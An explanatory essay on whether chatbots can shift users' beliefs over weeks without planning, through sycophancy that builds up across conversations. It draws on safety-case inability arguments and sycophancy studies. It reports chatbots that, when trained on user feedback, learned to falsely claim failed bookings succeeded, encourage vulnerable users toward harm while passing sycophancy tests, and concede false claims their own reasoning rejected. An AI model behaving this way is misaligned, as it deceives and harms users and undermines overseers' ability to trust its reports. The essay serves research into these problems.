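# Can a chatbot change what people believe over weeks without planning to?

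## What is the argument, and what is it an answer to?

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which learn to write by predicting very large amounts of text. Developers then train these models further, partly on people's judgements of their replies. Some users talk to the same chatbot every day for months about work, politics, illness and their families. AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems cause harm and how to prevent it, want to know whether these conversations can change what a person believes, wants or depends on, and whether they could do so without the chatbot aiming to.

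A chatbot may not need a plan to change what someone believes over several weeks. Training gives a model dispositions, which are stable ways of responding that recur in similar situations whether or not the model pursues anything through them. A disposition to flatter or agree operates in the fortieth conversation as it did in the first. Its small effects may add up to cumulative influence, a change in a person that repeated interactions produce together and that one interaction would not produce. This argument is a reply to the reassuring view that a model cannot change someone's beliefs over weeks if it cannot keep to a plan for that long. On that view, such a change requires a plan, meaning a represented goal with steps chosen now because of what they will make possible in later conversations.

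### Safety cases and inability arguments

The reassurance belongs in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Six industries in the United Kingdom use safety cases. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes what one might look like for advanced AI and sorts the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that the system cannot cause the harm (inability), that monitoring and other restrictions would stop the harm (control), that the system would behave well even if it could cause the harm (trustworthiness), or that credible AI advisers vouch for the system (deference).

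An inability argument starts with a red team, people whose job is to attack the system. They list the strategies by which the system or its users could bring about an unacceptable outcome. For each strategy they design a proxy task, a harmless test that any system able to carry out the strategy ought to pass. The developer then trains the model further on the proxy task (fine-tuning), for example on human demonstrations, since a model may have an ability that ordinary prompting does not bring out. If the model still fails, the developer concludes that it cannot carry out the strategy. This conclusion also depends on the assumptions that fine-tuning draws out hidden abilities, that the model will not pick up the missing ability while in use, and that the red team is roughly as good at finding strategies as the users and the models are. Clymer and colleagues concede that a developer may struggle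 to justify the assumption about the red team, because no team thinks of every strategy. They also expect inability arguments to stop working as systems grow more capable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) similarly predicts that early safety cases will probably rest on inability and that later ones will need something else.

The argument being challenged applies this template to manipulation. A manipulation campaign lasting several weeks needs a goal that persists across conversations and some record of how far the user has moved. Models cannot reliably hold a goal or track progress for that long, so they cannot carry out sustained manipulation. A suitable proxy task might be to move a simulated user from one opinion to another specified opinion over twenty separate sessions.

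This argument is a reconstruction, though two passages in Clymer and colleagues come close to it. They suggest that developers could evaluate how well the model plans in order to discount strategies the red team has missed. They also list "non-agency" among the properties that might make a system trustworthy, because a system may need to plan creatively and pursue dangerous goals to cause a catastrophe. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) also support the intuition in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, where they point out that a recommender system cannot addict a user in a single step, and that optimising over many steps gives a system more opportunities for manipulation.

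### How long can models hold on to a goal?

The claim about what models cannot do concerns long-horizon coherence, the ability to keep pursuing one goal consistently over many steps or a long time. The best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in a human expert's working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR, an evaluation nonprofit, reports it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as it tests new models. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable on its existing tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a newer update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models, including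 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks of about a working week and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. He adds that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Figures from real work are much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents succeeded on 46% of the company's own research tasks lasting two to four hours and 35% of those lasting four to eight. The writer and investor Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from such internal data that at 80% reliability the horizon is around nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Models are particularly weak at judgement. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

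None of these numbers measures persuasion. METR's established suite consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, all self-contained and automatically scored, and the horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long a model can act on its own. The scale is uneven even for software. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that a model gets from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A month of daily half-hour conversations comes to about fifteen hours, less than a working week, so length alone no longer puts a campaign safely beyond the best models. But persuasion is messy, has no automatic score, and is spread over sessions between which a model may keep little memory. Success at debugging is therefore weak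 evidence either that a model can persuade someone over weeks or that it can't. A developer who wanted to rely on a model being unable to do this would have to test it directly.

METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. By the same logic, agreeing with somebody in thirty conversations is a very short task done thirty times, so it requires no long-horizon coherence.

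### The reply in four premises

The reply can grant everything the inability argument claims about planning. It denies that planning is necessary, and it rests on four premises.

1. **The tendency recurs in every conversation.** A chatbot that flatters on Monday and contradicts on Tuesday might push in no consistent direction.
2. **Each conversation moves the user a little.** The movement might be towards more confidence in an opinion the user brought along, or towards asking the chatbot before asking a friend.
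3. **Enough of the movement carries over to the next conversation.** Carry-over is the share of a shift made in one conversation that is still present in the person at the next.
4. **The total is large and harmful enough to matter.** How large that is depends on the safety case. Clymer and colleagues write about catastrophes, with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage as examples, but they allow that others may use the term "safety case" for lesser harms.

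The reply needs all four premises, so a developer could defeat it by showing that any one of them is false. If premise 4 is false, the model is safe in this respect because the effect is small, whether or not it can plan. Only showing that premise 3 is false would restore the inability argument itself. Suppose that whatever a conversation does to the user has worn off by the next evening. The thirtieth agreeable conversation then leaves her where the first did, and only a system that deliberately built one session on another could take her further. A model that cannot plan would therefore be unable to do the harm.

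No test of planning can settle any of the four, because a model may fail every proxy task the red team sets and still agree with its users every day. The problem starts at the first step of the template, where the red team lists strategies. Systems don't pursue dispositions, so a team that looks only for things a system might pursue can overlook them.

### The same user and the same month

Suppose a woman has quarrelled with her brother over their late mother's flat. She half suspects that he cheated her, and she talks it over with a chatbot every evening for a month.

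In one version of the month, the chatbot aims to make her certain of the fraud. In the first week it mostly listens and collects grievances. When she mentions a cousin who takes her brother's side, it asks what the cousin stands to gain. One evening she is feeling fond of her brother, so it drops the subject and returns to it two days later. In the other version, the chatbot has no such aim. Each evening it tells her that her reading of events makes sense. She comes back a little surer and puts her case a little more strongly, and it agrees with that too. If all four premises hold, either version can end with her no longer answering her brother's calls.

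| What an observer sees or tries | Chatbot with a target belief | Chatbot that only agrees | Tells them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her belief on day thirty | Certain of the fraud | Certain of the fraud | No |
| Her own account of the month | It understood her | It understood her | No |
| The transcript of one ordinary evening | Sympathy, agreement | Sympathy, agreement | Seldom |
| She begins the month sure that he is honest | Works towards the fraud anyway | Agrees that he is honest | Yes |
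| She changes her mind halfway through | Looks for another way to the target | Changes with her | Yes |
| Contradicting her tonight would help later | Contradicts her | Agrees | Yes |
| The operator wipes its memory every night | Loses its place, at least for a while | Carries on as before | Partly |

We can tell the two apart by changing something and watching how the chatbot responds. Carroll and colleagues report a definition from earlier work on agency that is also based on how a system responds to change. It says that an agent is roughly a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world in a different way. Wiping the chatbot's memory is a weaker test, because a capable planner could work out roughly where it had got to from the woman's next message. But it does show how the agreeing chatbot manages without memory. The woman brings yesterday's conclusion with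 her, and the chatbot only has to agree with it.

Some observations, such as surveys of users' beliefs and records of how often users return, cannot distinguish a chatbot that plans to change beliefs from one that changes them without planning. A large measured shift in beliefs therefore does not prove that the chatbot planned it, and beliefs may still have shifted even if a search for plans finds none.

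### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

Influence is the broadest of the three terms. It covers any change a system causes in a person, and it is not bad in itself. Carroll and colleagues observe that almost any AI system in contact with people will influence them, and that a program that orders mathematics exercises to help pupils learn would be useless if it didn't influence them. They call influence persuasion when the person knows about it and meaningfully assents to it, and coercion when the person knows about it but does not assent. Manipulation normally involves some covertness, and they describe its possible definitions along four dimensions.

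An *incentive* exists when a behaviour raises the reward that a system receives in training. Models that learn from human approval probably have an incentive to win it by any available means, including agreement. *Intent* is present when one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This fits the chatbot with a target but not the other one. *Covertness* is how unaware the person is of the way the system is attempting to change her. The woman can see that the chatbot agrees with her, but she may not realise that it would have agreed with her brother just as readily. One proposal in the paper is to judge *harm* by asking whether she would have been better off, on balance, without the system's action. That comparison is hard to make because people also change on their own, and deciding which changes are bad requires a value judgement.

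Philosophers disagree about how much intent manipulation requires. According to Carroll and colleagues, Daniel Susser and his co-authors define manipulation as intentional and covert influence on someone's decisions that exploits weaknesses in how the person decides. By that definition, the agreeing chatbot manipulates nobody. Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need not be aware of an intent to manipulate, so long as he intends to achieve some aim and is reckless about how. The agreeing chatbot meets her condition only if winning the user's approval counts as an aim. Carroll and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how to measure intent in an AI system, but that a definition without intent would include a system that did something covert and harmful once, by accident, while trying out actions. That objection has little force against a disposition, which by definition recurs.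 *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses intent to separate incidental manipulation from a systematic pattern that aims at an outcome. Steady agreement fits neither description well, because it is systematic but has no aim.

More recent work has the same difficulty. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that is hidden from the user, but it measures the shift in the user's beliefs, which could occur without any such objective. For a safety case, the outcome matters more than whether it counts as manipulation. A developer who proves that a model cannot manipulate in Susser's sense has ruled out the month in which the chatbot has a target, but has not addressed the month in which it only agrees.

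## Where do a chatbot's stable tendencies come from, and how stable are they?

A chatbot can only agree with someone every evening for a month if its tendency to agree lasts from one conversation to the next, which is premise 1 of the reply. The most studied tendency is sycophancy, which means agreeing with, affirming or flattering the user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Researchers have found it in nearly every chatbot tested since 2023, though to very different degrees. They disagree about which stage of training causes it, and the answer affects how easily a developer could remove it.

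### How ratings of single replies can reward agreement

Developers build a chatbot in stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example replies that people or existing models have written. Preference training usually follows, in three steps:

1. Raters read two replies to the same message and pick the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices, so that it can give any reply a score.
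3. The chatbot writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning changes the chatbot so that high-scoring kinds of reply become more common.

Raters judge a reply when they read it, and nobody checks how the user is doing a month later. If raters slightly favour replies that agree with them, the reward model learns to score agreement slightly higher, even when it is unwarranted, and the chatbot learns to agree more. Training can also make the chatbot warmer in this way, because a kind reply is pleasant to read even when it is inaccurate. The chatbot does not need to represent the user's approval as a goal at any step.

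Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found evidence for the first link in this chain. They took 15,000 pairs of replies that crowdworkers had compared for Anthropic and had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. Then they fitted a model of the raters' choices:

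P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here φ is +1 if reply A shows more of a feature, −1 if reply B does and 0 if they are equal. The weight α measures how much the feature matters, and σ converts the sum into a probability. This simple model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices that were not used to fit it, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of a rater's choice. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points.

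Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually won, but it lost 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The researchers had picked each flattering reply as the best of 4,096 attempts, so these rates apply to very persuasive flattery rather than ordinary flattery.

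The evidence for the last link, from reward model to chatbot, is mixed. As Anthropic trained Claude 2 by reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work because the user liked it. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from another model, mistakes of this kind became rarer. Claude 2 was also already sycophantic before this training began.

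### Are the raters to blame?

Agreement is often the right response, so a rater who prefers an agreeable reply may simply be preferring a correct one. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines sycophancy as endorsing a claim the model should have corrected or qualified. The team, mostly from Meta, examined three collections of human preferences. They first measured how far raters favoured agreement of any kind, then compared cases where the user was right with cases where the user was not. In the Anthropic data, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which samples raters in five countries. The preference for agreement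 was often strongest where the user was right.

There were exceptions. When users made invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The preference seems to depend a good deal on who rates the replies and what they are asked to judge.

AI models now do some of the rating, and their instructions can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring guides for 20 attractive values, including empathy and supportiveness. The request did not mention sycophancy, yet the guide for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to score well on each guide and, separately, on a guide for the opposite value. The gap in inappropriate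 agreement between the two versions grew from 0.34 points after 10 training steps to 2.95 after 1,000. The effect was small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. Among 20 values picked at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. Still, a developer can evidently make a model more sycophantic by asking for kindness. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite Lujain Ibrahim and others, who found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

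*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) challenges the usual account more directly. The researchers ran three sycophancy tests on three small models (OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3), using published copies from each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, each model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. On a test of flattery in personal advice, for example, SmolLM3's score rose from 41.2% after pre-training to 76.6% after fine-tuning, then fell to 74.2% after preference training.

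This result may not hold for all chatbots, because the three models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters and none of them learned from its own users' approval, unlike some commercial chatbots. Fine-tuning may also pass on raters' older preferences if models shaped by those preferences wrote the example replies, since the new model can learn flattery by imitating them. Both papers make it hard to attribute sycophancy to raters alone. Several stages of training can produce it, so a developer who corrects only the preference data may find that most of it remains.

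### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI began to release on 24 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not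 fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good before the release, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model, as one would expect if it flattered them. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users' signals were positive. On the night of Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It later promised to treat sycophantic behaviour as a reason to block a release.

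This account comes from OpenAI, which called it an early assessment. The company published no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so how much the signal contributed is uncertain. Nobody at OpenAI had set out to make the chatbot flatter people, but a combination of modest changes altered its manner on a service with 500 million weekly users.

### Can training supply an aim that the model lacks?

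Users who give a thumbs-up are rating their own conversation, whereas paid raters usually judge someone else's. A chatbot trained on users' approval can therefore learn which kinds of user respond to which kinds of reply. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model already trained to be safe, and used other models to simulate the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated ones, then repeated the process with the new version.

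The conversations covered four situations and lasted only one or two exchanges:

- People told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and liked it when the chatbot supported them. It learned to encourage them.
- A booking tool failed where the user could not see it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.
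- Some users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and gave higher ratings later if they had tried it and enjoyed it. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks.
- With people who asked political questions, the chatbot learned to agree strongly, however extreme their views.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from hints in their background, such as overdependence on the therapist, and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Standard sycophancy tests did not detect the difference. Mixing in ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out bad conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting the chatbot replaced its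 lies with subtler attempts to talk users out of the trip.

The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of the feedback was unrealistic. Their experiment shows what this kind of training can produce once a few people reward the wrong thing, but not how often real users do so.

It is unclear whether the chatbot acquired an aim. When the researchers let it write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often it showed a willingness to manipulate or deceive users for their supposed benefit. It rarely gave a harmful motive without appealing to the user's well-being. This is weak evidence about its aims, because the written reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at a reply. The therapy results also fit a simpler description, in which the chatbot learned a rule to encourage one kind of person and advise another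 kind normally. The definition in the previous section requires an agent to adapt when its actions have different effects. Here the chatbot adapted between rounds, when the researchers retrained it, so the chatbot and its training process together may meet that definition even if the chatbot alone does not.

The same reasoning applies over weeks if developers train on longer outcomes. Let *x*ₜ be a user's message on day *t* and *y*ₜ the chatbot's reply. Training on single replies uses messages from a fixed collection and raises the expected score *r*(*x*ₜ, *y*ₜ) of each reply separately, so changing what the user writes tomorrow does not raise a reply's score. Training on retention raises the expected value of a single score *R*(*x*₁, *y*₁, …, *x*₃₀, *y*₃₀) for the month, which might be 1 if the user still visits on day thirty and 0 otherwise. Tomorrow's message now depends partly on today's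 reply, so changing the user can raise the score.

The chatbot may still have no plan. Suppose the developer scores it on how often users come back, and they come back more often after months in which it asked about their family quarrels. Training then makes such questions more common. On any given evening the chatbot just asks one, and it doesn't need to plan for the effect over the month because the developer's score already measures that effect.

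Nobody has yet shown this over weeks in an experiment of this kind. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, but the process was unstable and did not produce notably more harm than training over one or two. They expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long-horizon training improve. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That could discourage flattery that people later regret, but it also lengthens the period over which training rewards an effect on the user.

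### Does the tendency hold across topics and long conversations?

Premise 1 requires only that a tendency recur, even if it doesn't appear every time. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, across four kinds of task. The assistants rated an argument more favorably if the user liked it, changed correct answers when challenged, adjusted answers to fit a user's guess, and repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

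Personal disputes are closer to the case of the woman and her brother. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave five models ten conflicts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. With no other information about the user, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to suggest any fault on the user's part in 30% of its replies, and GPT 4.1 Mini in 73%. If GPT 4.1 Mini's rate held over the woman's month, she would be told on about one evening in four that she might be partly to blame. Whether those conversations would offset the others depends on how much of each one she remembers.

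How readily a chatbot agrees also depends on how the user talks. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 test messages and varied how open the imagined user seemed to disagreement. On average, 14 models agreed inappropriately 14.0% of the time with the most open users and 34.2% with the least open, so they were least likely to contradict the people who most needed it. A person's openness to disagreement about a family quarrel probably doesn't change much from one evening to the next, so the chatbot's responses may vary less for one person than across all users.

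A model that disagrees at first can also give in as a conversation continues. In *SycEval*, an earlier benchmark, Aaron Fanous and colleagues challenged models' answers about mathematics and medicine with increasingly strong rebuttals, from a plain contradiction to a made-up citation. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, cites *SycEval*'s headline figure of sycophancy in 58.19% of cases. But *FIGS* (2026) points out that this figure includes cases where the model corrected a wrong answer after a challenge. Made-up citations were the most effective at getting models to replace correct answers with wrong ones.

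Models give in more often in longer conversations. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) used one model to play a confident, mistaken user who never backs down and offers a new argument every time. The model being tested had to hold its position for up to 25 turns. Half of the 200 starting questions contained a false factual assumption, and the other half contained a stereotype. The researchers counted a model as giving in only if it asserted the false claim as its own general view.

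| Model | False assumption, by turn 5 | By turn 25 | Stereotype, by turn 5 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

Even at the start, all four models failed to give the correct position on a false assumption in between 2% and 8% of the questions, and the table includes those cases. Claude Sonnet 5 also acted as the judge, which may have affected its own score. A person who checked 100 verdicts agreed with 88.

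When models gave in to a user, their reasoning often still contained the correct position. Tang and colleagues found this in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed where the reasoning was readable, so ignorance does not explain most of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, disagreed for eleven turns with a user who insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight, then agreed, although it had written in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie. Similarly, Kim and Khashabi (2025) found in *Challenging the Evaluator* that models endorsed a user's counterargument more readily when it arrived as a follow-up than when they compared both arguments side by side. Being in a conversation with the user seems to be part of what triggers the tendency to give in.

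Few real users argue as relentlessly as the simulated one, so the percentages do not predict how often models give in during ordinary use. The percentages are most informative about users who keep returning to a mistaken belief. A model that corrects such a user at first may still give in later.

### What changes when the chatbot remembers the user?

Many chatbots now keep a memory profile, a short summary of what the user has said before, and add it to later conversations, so a new session doesn't give the model a fresh start. The study by Jain and colleagues, from MIT and Penn State, is the most realistic test of how this memory affects a chatbot. Thirty-eight students used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for their ordinary questions over two weeks, averaging 90 queries on ten different days. The researchers then asked five models for advice on the ten Reddit conflicts, with and without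 each student's history.

Adding a memory profile raised the rate of uncritical replies by an estimated 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. The full conversations raised it by only 2 to 12 points for these models. For Llama 4 Scout, the conversations added 25 points, while the profile made no significant difference. Neither affected GPT 5.1 significantly. Some models also became more agreeable after conversations unrelated to the student, so part of the effect may come from placing any long text before the question.

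This study compared replies with and without the history accumulated over two weeks of use. It did not track the rate of sycophancy from day to day, so it does not show that chatbots grow more sycophantic over that period, though people sometimes take it as evidence that they do. It also did not measure whether the students' beliefs changed. The researchers built the profiles with their own method because commercial companies do not reveal exactly how theirs work.

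The larger test by Bhattacharjee and colleagues used invented users and found smaller effects. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 6.97 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect, and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly lowered the rate. The user's own profile had a smaller effect when a long conversation separated it from the message. In its account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

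Memory makes the tendency worse in some models, but premise 1 doesn't require it. The woman brings yesterday's conclusion to the chatbot either way, though the chatbot may be more likely to accept it when a memory profile is switched on.

### Is the tendency shrinking?

Some newer models do very well on short tests. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models without a profile, rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, and some Claude models were close to zero. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged it. The two tests measure different things, but that probably doesn't fully explain such a large change.

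Progress is uneven, though. In 41% of its replies to the Reddit conflicts, GPT 5.1 failed to suggest any fault, compared with 30% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Good results on single messages also do not guarantee resistance in long conversations. Claude Sonnet 5, which is newer than the Claude models that scored near zero, gave way on 74% of SPINE's false assumptions by turn 25. Even GPT-5.6 Terra, the most resistant of the four commercial models tested, gave way on 65%.

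Nobody has run the same long test on successive generations of models, so we don't know how sycophancy has changed over time in long conversations, which matter most here. According to measurements from late 2026, developers can push sycophancy close to zero in single-message tests, but current models still often yield to someone who persists.

### If developers can train it away, is it stable?

One could object that a tendency developers can remove is not stable. OpenAI reversed its GPT-4o update within days. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) described light fine-tuning on examples in which a statement's truth had nothing to do with the user's opinion. The resulting models repeated users' opinions up to 10% less often on questions without a correct answer.

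But a model's trained tendencies don't fade between a user's visits just because further training could remove them. To affect her beliefs, a tendency needs to last only as long as she is exposed to it. If the developer does remove the tendency, premise 1 becomes false for that model.

A chatbot can score better on tests for a tendency and still have it. When Williams and colleagues added safety examples to their therapy chatbot's training, it scored better on public tests but kept encouraging vulnerable users. Later changes can also undo a fix. OpenAI believes the combined changes in its GPT-4o update weakened the reward signal that had been limiting flattery.

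The objection does weaken a version of the argument that assumes the chatbot stays the same all month. Developers update their models, so the woman might use a flattering chatbot for one week and a more candid one for the next three. Its influence on her would then vary over the month, and the effect would depend on how much the first week still affected her when the update arrived.

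## How can replies chosen one at a time move a person's beliefs over weeks?

A chatbot that remembers nothing from earlier conversations can still have a cumulative effect, because the user remembers them. For example, a user states a view, the chatbot agrees, and she ends the evening slightly more confident. The next evening she states the view more strongly, and the chatbot agrees again. In mathematical models of this loop, a user can become nearly certain of a false belief without the chatbot planning it, but only under assumptions that real users may not meet.

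### A conversation in four steps

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modelled a user who is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In the model they are safe, but she starts at 50%. She is an ideal Bayesian, meaning that she revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, given what she takes the evidence to be. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

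1. **The user states an opinion.** She picks it at random in proportion to her beliefs, so if she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. **The chatbot draws two facts.** These are like the day's headlines. Each points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
3. **The chatbot chooses a reply.** An impartial reply reports one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic reply is whichever claim most raises her confidence in the opinion she has just stated, even if the claim is false.
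4. **The user updates her belief.** She assumes that the reply was impartial and counts it as new evidence.

The chatbot's choice in step 3 does not depend on any earlier or later round, and only the user's belief passes from one round to the next. The chatbot also has no preferred answer, and would defend vaccines if she had just praised them. Chandra and colleagues write that if she ends up confident, this is an emergent result of the interaction "rather than a planned outcome".

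### How quickly doubt becomes certainty

The arithmetic is easiest with odds, which are the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its opposite. Bayes's rule then becomes a multiplication:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if it is false)

A fact that points towards danger turns up with probability 3/5 if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe. Each message with such a fact therefore multiplies her odds on danger by 1.5, and each message pointing the other way divides them by 1.5. If she receives *n* more messages for danger than against it, her odds go from 1 to 1.5ⁿ. Although each message is weak evidence by itself, three extra messages for danger take her from 50% to 77%, six to 92%, and twelve to just over 99%.

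Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy, from 0% to 100% of replies in steps of ten percentage points. They counted the conversations in which the user became at least 99% sure of the false belief at any point. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. Under these settings, the chance of ever receiving twelve more misleading facts than correct ones is about 0.8%. When every reply was sycophantic, it happened in half of the conversations. The replies then don't depend on the truth, so the user is as likely to become certain of the false answer as of the true one. Even at 10% sycophancy, the rate was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot.

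The loop gets stronger as she becomes surer, because she then states the false opinion more often. Suppose half of the replies are sycophantic and her belief in the false claim is *b*. The chance that the next message supports the false claim is

½ × 2/5 + ½ × *b*

This exceeds one half once *b* is above 60%. Below that point the messages tend to pull her back towards the truth, and above it they tend to push her further away. If fewer than one reply in six is sycophantic, there is no such point, and even a user who is almost certain of the false claim tends to drift back. A run counted even if the user reached 99% only once, so some of the users counted at 10% sycophancy would probably have recovered later.

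A chatbot that makes things up might mislead people whether or not it agrees with them. To check this, the researchers tested a chatbot that made random claims regardless of what the user had said. It also led some users to false certainty, but less often than the sycophantic chatbot did at every level above zero. Agreement misleads more often because each message makes the next one more likely to point the same way, which random errors don't do.

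The level of sycophancy in real chatbots is uncertain. Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate it at 50% to 70%, based on *SycEval*, but those figures include cases where a chatbot rightly corrected itself, and rates differ widely between models.

### Truthful chatbots and warned users

Stopping the chatbot from saying anything false only partly solves the problem. Chandra and colleagues tested a sycophantic chatbot that could report only true facts but could choose which one. Users reached false certainty less often, but the rate still increased with sycophancy and was significantly elevated at a sycophancy level of 10%.

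A chatbot can mislead a user just by selecting which facts to report. In a simple calculation, an impartial chatbot reports a misleading fact 40% of the time. When the user has just said that vaccines are dangerous, a sycophantic chatbot with two facts to choose from can report a misleading one whenever either is misleading, which happens 64% of the time. With five facts, this rises to 92%. A chatbot that searches the web has far more than five facts to choose from on most subjects, so accurate citations alone offer limited protection.

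The researchers also modelled a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often, and who works out from its replies both how sycophantic it is and what the truth is. With this warning, the rate of false certainty fell sharply, to around 1% on the paper's charts, though it remained above the impartial baseline when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50% it fell again, because constant agreement is easy to notice. Warned users did worse with a chatbot that selected true facts than with one that invented them, probably because selection is harder to detect.

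Chandra and colleagues regard their ideal user as an upper limit on how well people can resist, but this limit applies only to people who take the chatbot's replies seriously as evidence. Someone who stubbornly ignores a chatbot's opinions is less rational in the model's sense, but safer. Other people may do worse than the warned user in the model. The paper cites several studies in which some participants who noticed the flattery became sceptical, while others accepted it as valid or even welcomed it.

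### The average stays put while individuals grow surer

A second model explains why this kind of influence could be hard to see in a survey. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) also starts with a Bayesian user who states a hypothesis drawn from her own beliefs. The chatbot then gives her an example of what she would expect to see if that hypothesis were true, and she mistakes it for an example of what the world is like.

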